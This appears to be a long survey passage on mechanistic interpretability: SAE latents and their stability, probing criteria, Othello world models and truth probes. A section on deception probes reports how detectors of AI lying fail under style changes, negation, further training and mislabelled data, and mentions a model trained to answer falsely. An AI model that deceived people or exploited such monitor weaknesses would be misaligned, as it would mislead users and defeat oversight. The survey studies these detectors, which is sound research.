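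An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding latents together, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not prove the rival picture right. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be the same. We could use them to rebuild many words, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. This is a good reply to any argument that something is a real part of a thing because it can be used to rebuild it, whether or not the subject is meaning.

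Grindrod then finds that four latents in one small SAE contributed noticeably to the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum, was for "grow" and its inflections. The others, at 15% or less, were for the ending "-ing", the first person, and verbs involving the body. Nearly all of the meaning of "growing" was therefore in a latent for the word "grow" itself. A random sample from another model included latents for air conditioning systems and video compression standards, which are not basic meanings.

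Sparsity pushes larger dictionaries further away from basic meanings. A dictionary that could describe coloured shapes with *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green* may instead learn six latents, one for each combination, such as *red circle*, so that only one has to be active at a time. If a dictionary has a separate latent for Lily, it may also learn *women's names other than Lily* instead of *women's names*. Newer SAEs that encourage a hierarchy of general and specific latents reduce these problems, but Grindrod finds no clear evidence that they recover basic meanings.

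Grindrod concludes that latents are units of meaning, as words are, and belong to the same network of similarities. One difficulty is that a third direction lies between any two, so there might be infinitely many features to connect. Grindrod replies that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. But that is an intuition about human meanings, and a network might well use the points in between.

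Grindrod's argument does not refute Beckmann and Queloz, because a latent for "grow" could be a real vehicle that the network uses without being a building block of meaning. The argument counts against one account of contents, and most of it would hold even if every latent corresponded to a real part of the network.

### What each position predicts

The disagreement is partly about how to interpret evidence, so no single experiment will settle it, but the positions do lead us to expect different results.

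| Position | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature hypothesis | A larger catalogue of readable latents eventually accounts for every behaviour | A mechanism that resists description in terms of single directions |
| Realism about some features | Independent methods find the same vehicles, with specific effects on ordinary inputs | Latents that depend on the method or do nothing in normal use |
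| Real patterns | Different dictionaries can each improve compression and prediction | Latents that shorten descriptions but never improve predictions |
| Egan's deflationism | Vehicles stay the same while useful labels vary with the purpose of the explanation | One assignment of contents that works best for every purpose |
| Fictionalism | Labels can be useful even if no fact makes them true | Successes that only a real relation of representation could explain |
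| Entity realism | Control over a latent survives changes in the theory of what it represents | Effects that any neighbouring direction produces equally well |
| Grindrod's holism | A latent's meaning depends on its neighbours, and no small stock of basic meanings emerges | A stable set of simple latents from which word meanings can be built |

The realist prediction about independent methods is the easiest to test, since anyone can train a dictionary twice and compare the results. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) adds that if networks discover real patterns, networks with different architectures should converge on them. But two networks trained on the same language could converge because they learned the same facts about it, even if they store and use those facts differently. Convergence would therefore be good evidence that the contents are real patterns in the data, but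 much weaker evidence that the networks have the same vehicles.

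## Decoding experiments: what a successful probe shows

Probes can often predict a chosen property very well from a network's activations. Whether this shows that the network *represents* the property depends on what representing involves. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives an account that experimenters can test.

### Three criteria for representation

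Harding divides a network at the site under study. The upstream part turns an input $s$ into an activation $h(s)$, and the downstream part turns $h(s)$ into an output. She asks what it takes for the activations at that site, over all the inputs of some task, to represent a property $Z$, such as whether a word is a noun. Many philosophers of cognitive science accept some version of her three criteria:

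- *Information*: the activations carry information about $Z$.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about $Z$.

A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. Write $H(Z)$ for the uncertainty about the property, in bits, before anyone looks at the activation, and $H(Z \mid h)$ for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information is the difference, and the probe's expected loss $L$ on new inputs puts a floor under it:

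$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L.$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. In the two-bit network, which outputs $a$ and ignores $b$, $b$ equals 1 half the time, so $H(Z) = 1$ bit. A probe that reads $a$ and assigns a 90% chance to $b$ being equal to $a$ has a loss of about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about $b$, though they carry the full bit. A weak probe therefore sets no upper limit on the information in the activations, because a better probe might extract more.

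Testing whether a model uses $Z$ requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activation so that probes for $Z$ become less certain while probes for other properties keep giving the same predictions. The experimenter then checks whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If erasing grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was using number. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has damaged something else.

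The requirement to leave other probes' predictions unchanged matters in the two-bit network, where the coordinate for $a$ also predicts $b$. Erasing that coordinate changes the output, but it also ruins every probe for $a$, so the change in output supports no conclusion about $b$.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects an activation and checks whether the network performs better. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone suggests this is because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving other properties alone, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. This criterion matters because people often want to explain a network's mistakes, and a state that merely correlates with a property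 cannot misrepresent it.

Real experiments can only approximate these tests. Researchers can't train probes for every other property, and they don't know exactly how the downstream part of the network decodes the information, so Harding has to use probes as stand-ins for it. She suggests using linear probes no larger than necessary, but allows that evidence about a particular network could override both recommendations. She also accepts that if two properties are correlated strongly enough in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them an activation represents.

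### The same inference in brain research

Neuroscientists had this argument earlier. They train classifiers on recordings of brain activity, and in *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize what they call the *decoder's dictum*, the inference that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. Researchers still use the dictum. *Canonical template tracking*, for example, treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

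Researchers usually defend linear classifiers as a fair substitute for the next brain region, because brain regions probably combine the signals they receive from one another through something like a weighted sum. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too.

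The visual system is a useful place to test decoding because neuroscientists know a good deal about it from other methods. Classifiers can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from a scan of the viewer's brain. But each point in a typical scan averages over more than two millimetres of tissue, too coarse to pick out the columns of cells that respond to different tilts. The classifier may instead be using slight unevenness in how the scan samples the columns, or activity caused by the edges of the picture. In another study, classifiers identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from V5/MT+, a region specialized for motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is present. Recordings from single cells in macaques show that certain regions strongly represent the identity of faces, but a classifier could not recover it from scans of the same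 regions.

Part of this argument does not apply to neural networks, because much of the trouble comes from the scanner, and a researcher can record a network's activations exactly. But the point about greed applies in full, since nothing in a probe's training restricts it to information that later layers use.

Ritchie and colleagues still support decoding, but they want researchers to connect it to behaviour through a psychological model. In one line of work, people categorized what they saw faster when their brain response was further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts. Ritchie and colleagues consider a bare correlation with behaviour too weak, because a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use. Researchers who study neural networks can do better by changing the activation.

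### Is the probe doing the work?

A powerful probe might learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "ran" might count as tag 12 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, the probe can learn this *control task* only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

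A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's success is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though its accuracy on the real tags was slightly higher. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. The choice of score can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

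Hewitt and Liang hold that only the probe itself can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, after a method that had looked selective by other standards scored 74.5% on random tags. The objection is a good one, because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually carry the word's identity. By Harding's first criterion, they therefore contain information about the random tag too. Selectivity is a useful comparison of how easily a probe can extract two kinds of information, but a high score does not show that the network did anything to compute the real tags.

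Researchers still use control tasks, and recent ones better target the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states, taken from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, will succeed when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Performance is measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the layers of main interest, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

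### Information that the network does not need

Even a selective probe may find information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained models on versions of a task that did or did not require a property such as tense or the number of the subject. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. This held even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch, so they had not inherited the information from pretrained vectors.

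In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT to see what difference it made. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

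| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
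| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of the words right. The score was this high because BERT could see the words in this version of the test. Probes could find phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, where guessing gives under 60%, but removing this information did not lower BERT's score. When the experimenters hid the words, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases end lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Whether a network uses some information can therefore depend on the task, as Harding's definition allows.

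Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track importance, citing a rank correlation close to zero. But with six properties, they could detect only a very strong correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries supports their conclusion better than the statistic does. The result for dependencies is also weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 entries, and deleting 738 random directions brings accuracy down to 12.3%, so removing dependency information in particular lowers it by at most about five more points. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much more convincing.

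Harding points out that this method removes only what a linear probe can find, and that it can also delete information about other properties that share the same directions. If performance doesn't change, the network may still use the property nonlinearly, and if performance drops sharply, the loss of that other information may be the cause. Researchers have since tried removal methods that alter the representation less, as in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025).

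### A network that plays Othello

No one has a complete list of the variables a language model should compute, but the list for a board game is short. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model had to predict a legal next move from the list of squares played so far, without access to the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another version, trained with all games starting from one of the four possible opening moves removed, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

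Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With the black and white labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%.

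A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, and let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

$$m = c\,t \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = m\,t.$$

The colour $c$ is the product of $m$ and $t$, and no weighted sum of the two equals it. If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe for colour fails because the relation between $m$ and $c$ reverses with every turn. A nonlinear probe can succeed by multiplying $m$ and $t$ itself. In that case, the information about colour was present in the network, but the probe did part of the computation that Li and colleagues credited to the network.

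Both teams then altered the network's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them step by step until their nonlinear probe classified a chosen disc as the other colour. Nanda and colleagues instead added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer. They compared the network's top predictions in 1,000 test positions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

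| Change to the board | No intervention | Nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The network's moves followed the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the network uses information about the board to choose its moves.

### Whose variable did the probe find?

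Nanda and colleagues came up with the labels "mine" and "yours", which the network does not contain. One could therefore suspect that the probes found a variable that the researchers' own description had supplied.

Flipping a disc does not by itself rule out this suspicion. On black's turn, for example, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours". The nonlinear method computes a separate edit for each activation, so it could succeed whichever variable the network stores.

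The simpler method is more revealing because it uses one fixed direction for each square at each layer. If the network stored colour, a push that made a disc black would make it "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. The low error rate suggests that the network stores "mine" and "yours" instead, provided the test positions include both players' turns. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network sorting discs by owner.

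The researchers' description thus determined which variable they looked for, but not whether a linear probe would find it. The failure with black and white is an important part of the evidence, because if linear probes had succeeded with every way of describing the board, success with one of them would be little evidence of how the network stores the board.

This does not make ownership the only correct description. Linear probes also detect which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting the "flipped" direction also changes the predicted moves, reducing the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. The "empty" direction adds less than it might seem to, because it nearly restates the input. A square is empty if its name has not yet appeared in the list of moves.

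The board does not explain all the network's moves either. From about mid-game, the network often has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that late in the game it may use simpler rules that need only part of the board, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board still works in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, and a perfect probe for the board would not reveal the others.

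### Probes for truth

Researchers who probe language models for truth face the same problem of choosing between variables, with no set rules to guide them. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes trained to separate true from false statements failed when "not" was added to the same statements.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds the same failure and shows that it depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, where chance is 0.5, so they almost always scored false statements as truer than true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

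A natural explanation uses the same algebra as the Othello board. Let $m$ be 1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, and let $p$ be 1 if the sentence says "is in" and −1 if it says "is not in". The truth of the sentence is the product $m\,p$. In training data without negations, $p$ is always 1, so truth and $m$ are the same variable, and no amount of such data can show which of them the probe has learned. On negated sentences, truth is $-m$, so a probe that has learned $m$ will get the truth wrong every time.

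Something similar seems to happen with honesty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares truth probes fitted only on contexts in which a model complied with probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts. At the final layer, the compliant-only probes had an AUROC near zero, while the mixed probes reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. When a model always answers truthfully, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe can learn to detect either. A developer who saw only the failed probe might conclude that training had erased the model's knowledge of the truth, even though a different probe could still detect it.

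These results don't show how general a truth direction can be. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths and on several kinds of lying. The probes transferred well between most of these, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies in a setting where the expectation of honesty was reversed. A measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.98$). Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains some general truth directions and others specific to one domain. If so, a model has no single representation of truth for a probe to find.

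### Probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to warn people that a model is misleading them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from the probes' training data. It also cites a study in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar domains fell to 0.376 after the models were trained further, though not to evade the probe.

Probes can easily get high scores on tidy data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to separate honest answers from lies about twelve facts in geography, science or history separated them perfectly in the other two subjects. But *Rift* warns that the probe may have detected the surface structure of the template used for the lies. Changing the subject does not test for this, because all the lies came from the same template.

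In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) varied the style of the text instead. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style changed. Training on a variety of styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles absent from the training data. Probes that used a single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while those that used five or more dimensions did consistently well. This is evidence against a simple "deception direction", but not against using the higher-dimensional probes as detectors.

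More varied data cannot help if the labels are wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody has enough reliably labelled examples. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. To label a case as strategic, a researcher has to know what the system believes and what it is trying to do.

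A false statement can easily fail that standard, as can misleading behavior in animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then only plays in the garden may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any thought of what its owner will believe. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably carrying out a learned response, not trying to mislead Alice. Researchers often get a model to lie by placing it in a story that calls for a liar, and it is unclear whether the model is then deceiving anyone or following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case a statement that contradicts its usual answer could be sincere.

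Smith and colleagues recommend testing closely related situations. If a dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that suggests the whining is a habit. Experimenters can similarly vary a prompt to see whether a model's false statements depend on what it thinks the listener believes. They can also settle for detecting statements the model believes to be false, or take labels from its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues think these methods help but are not enough, and that for present models there may sometimes be no fact about which label is right.

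Harding's information test compares a probe's predictions with the true labels. If the labels record only which instructions the model received, a perfect score shows that the activations carry information about those instructions. The probe may also detect deception, but the score cannot show that it does. This problem arises even before we ask whether the network uses the information.

### A probe as an instrument and as a claim about structure

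Engineers use decoders to let people move a prosthetic limb with their brain signals. Ritchie and colleagues note that these engineers pay little attention to whether the decoder reads the signals the way the brain does, because they only need the limb to move correctly. Similarly, a probe used to monitor a network can be nonlinear, combine many directions, and rely on information that the network ignores. The usual reasons for preferring small linear probes mostly concern claims about structure.

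A probe used as an instrument needs to be calibrated under the conditions in which people will rely on it. Its test data should include cases where the property and its usual correlates don't occur together, such as negated sentences, dishonest answers, or lies in an unfamiliar style. Passing such a test supports the claim that the probe's readings track the property in cases like those, but not that they will still do so after further training. The readings are especially likely to stop tracking the property if the probe reads a by-product, since training could remove the by-product without changing what the network does.

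A researcher needs more than a successful probe to claim that the probe's direction is the network's own variable. The probe should be no more powerful than the method the later layers probably use to read the activation. Probes for rival descriptions should do worse, as those for black and white pieces did in Othello. The direction should also pass Harding's test for use.

The network's mistakes provide a further test. In Othello, one could look for positions where the probe decodes the wrong board, and check whether the network's illegal moves would be legal on that board. If so, correcting the activation should correct the moves. Nobody can yet make this correction for strategic deception, because it requires knowing the right label.

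## Repeated training and random-network controls: whether the construct depends on the method

Researchers can check a probe against labels, but they can't list in advance the latents an SAE should find. They can still test whether the latents depend on the network or on the procedure used to find them. If the latents are the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. If the network learned those units during training, an untrained network should not yield an equally convincing set.

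### Training the same dictionary twice

An SAE starts training from random parameters, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same activations in the same order. The activations came from one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model.

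The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average *cosine similarity*, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would produce in 768 dimensions, where even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2.

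Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these orphans were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the latent was active. Its paired latent in the other run responded to something unrelated, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

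Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs. This counts against the idea that each run samples real features from a stock too large for any dictionary to hold, because larger dictionaries should then cover more of the stock and overlap more. It does not quite refute the idea, since a larger dictionary also has more rare latents, which get less training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features that the network uses.

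### How consistent is consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They want researchers to report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error, and they argue that good training choices can make it high. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents with directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$, they measure it by

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \bigl|\cos(d_i, d'_j)\bigr|.$$

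TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation, reached an average cosine of 0.80 on Pythia 160M. This is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it looks, because their figure is the share of pairs above a threshold. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only 50% would count as shared. The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, since 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Song and colleagues also studied a different site in the model, used half as many latents, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results for each type of SAE. Their 0.80 is therefore closer to what tuning can achieve than to what a typical published dictionary would score.

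Consistency rises steeply with how often a latent is active. The rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners. The 33 *dense* latents, active on between about 3% and 59% of tokens, averaged 0.96. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most active latents tended to recur in every run. The dense latents are the best evidence that some SAE latents do not depend on the seed, but they are a tiny part of a dictionary of 16,384.

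Song and colleagues also offer a reason to expect consistency. Suppose that a dictionary satisfies the *spark condition*, which says that two different combinations of at most $k$ latents never produce the same activation. A theorem then guarantees that, given suitable data, any two such dictionaries that rebuild every activation perfectly with at most $k$ latents are the same, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The guarantee is far out of reach in practice. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and for $n$ latents the theorem's set of examples has

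$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

members. With $n = 8{,}192$ and $k = 64$, this number has more than 300 digits. TopK SAEs can do well with much less data than that, however. In an artificial test with 16 true features, the theorem would call for about 940,000 examples, but a TopK SAE scored 0.97 against the true features after training on 50,000.

Another artificial test shows that a dictionary can contain the right features and still vary between runs. Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features. Its latents matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a score of only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature about equally well, so different runs make different but valid choices. The score of 0.95 uses only the best 80 latents, so it does not show that the other 80 were valid.

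### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also choose how many latents a dictionary has, and this choice may matter as much as the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define *canonical* units as unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). Retraining tests uniqueness, and they devised tests for the other two properties.

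Leask and colleagues tested completeness by *stitching*: they added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how well the smaller one then reconstructed the activations. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. If a latent from the larger dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. They could avoid this by removing the latent's counterparts from the smaller dictionary when they added it.

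For example, the dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. When that phrase appeared, squared error rose by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were new in this sense.

Incompleteness alone would be a reason to train larger dictionaries, but Leask and colleagues also found that a large dictionary's latents often have parts. They trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE that reconstructs the direction of each of another SAE's latents from a few *meta-latents*. It had 2,304 meta-latents for 49,152 latents and used about four per latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given explanations of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five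 options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. It is therefore hard to say which dictionary contains the real units, since the small one misses information, the large one includes compound latents, and no size in between is clearly right.

The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. The meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the Einstein latent's supposed parts may leave out much of it. And as Grindrod argued with his example of printed words cut into columns, pieces that can be used to rebuild something are not necessarily its parts. The network might use the Einstein direction as a single unit that happens to lie near the directions of related concepts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they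 recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Two runs can show only whether a latent reappeared once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated each latent's probability of reappearing. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if any latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

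The reported figures for this setup differ slightly, with either 45% or 52% of latents stable and either 8% or 10% unstable. The rest reappeared in some runs but not others. More training helped only up to a point, since about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable latents still harmed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing the stable ones did.

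Stability depended heavily on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable. This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1 SAEs are more consistent than TopK ones, and conflicts with Song and colleagues' ranking. But the L1 dictionary explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK, so someone who wanted only stability could get it by accepting a worse description of the network.

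Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether unstable latents vary at random or within limits. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found largely the same plane. An SAE can use different sets of latents to describe many directions in a plane.

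Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different runs occupy approximately the same subspace. But this subspace is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 (about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768), compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents. Knowing that a latent lies in a 450-dimensional subspace does little to explain a behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that their artificial example shows how instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises that way.

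### Crowded latents recur more

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents in crowded regions, where many neighbours point in similar directions, are more stable. They had expected the opposite, as one might if shared subspaces were the main cause of instability. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds and the same matching threshold of 0.7. They measured crowding as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

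Crowding predicted a latent's stability with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, while how often the latent was active gave 0.61. Adding four other statistics from a single training run raised the AUROC to 0.87, so researchers may be able to identify likely unstable latents without more training runs.

A latent in a crowded region has more chances to match something by accident. To check for this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no latent passed the matching threshold. They also compared when matched latents were active. Their activity had a correlation of typically 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match in the other run. The runs had apparently found the same latent rather than different directions in the same region.

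Stability also depended heavily on $k$, the number of latents allowed to be active at once. It was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$, and only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents in the $k = 256$ dictionary were never active, but even among those that were, only about 16% were stable. The spark condition may explain this. Two different combinations of $k$ latents can involve up to $2k$ directions, and at most 512 directions can be independent in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. At $k = 256$ the condition is at its limit, and requiring sparsity does little to narrow the choice of dictionary.

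All of these SAEs, like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, were trained on the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, so stability could be lower if the data order also varied between runs.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Researchers commonly evaluate latents by *automated interpretation*. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes an explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to judge where the latent is active in other texts, and more accurate judgements give a higher score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores depend on the network having learned anything.

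SAEs were trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a further control, where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

One random version had a latent in layer 20 that responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". A network that has learned nothing could support such a latent because the word enters as a particular vector, and random layers transform that vector in the same way each time it occurs. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since any one word is rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this sparsity.

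The activations do carry information about the word "Stark", so its latent meets the weaker standard of information being present. But the latent's clear explanation doesn't show that the network had learned a concept. As Heap and colleagues say, an SAE might be faithfully describing a very simple computation.

Trained networks also differed from random ones in their later layers, where latents responded to a wider range of words and some of these broad latents still had good explanations. In random networks, the latents that were easy to explain mostly responded to one or a few words. An average interpretability score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks.

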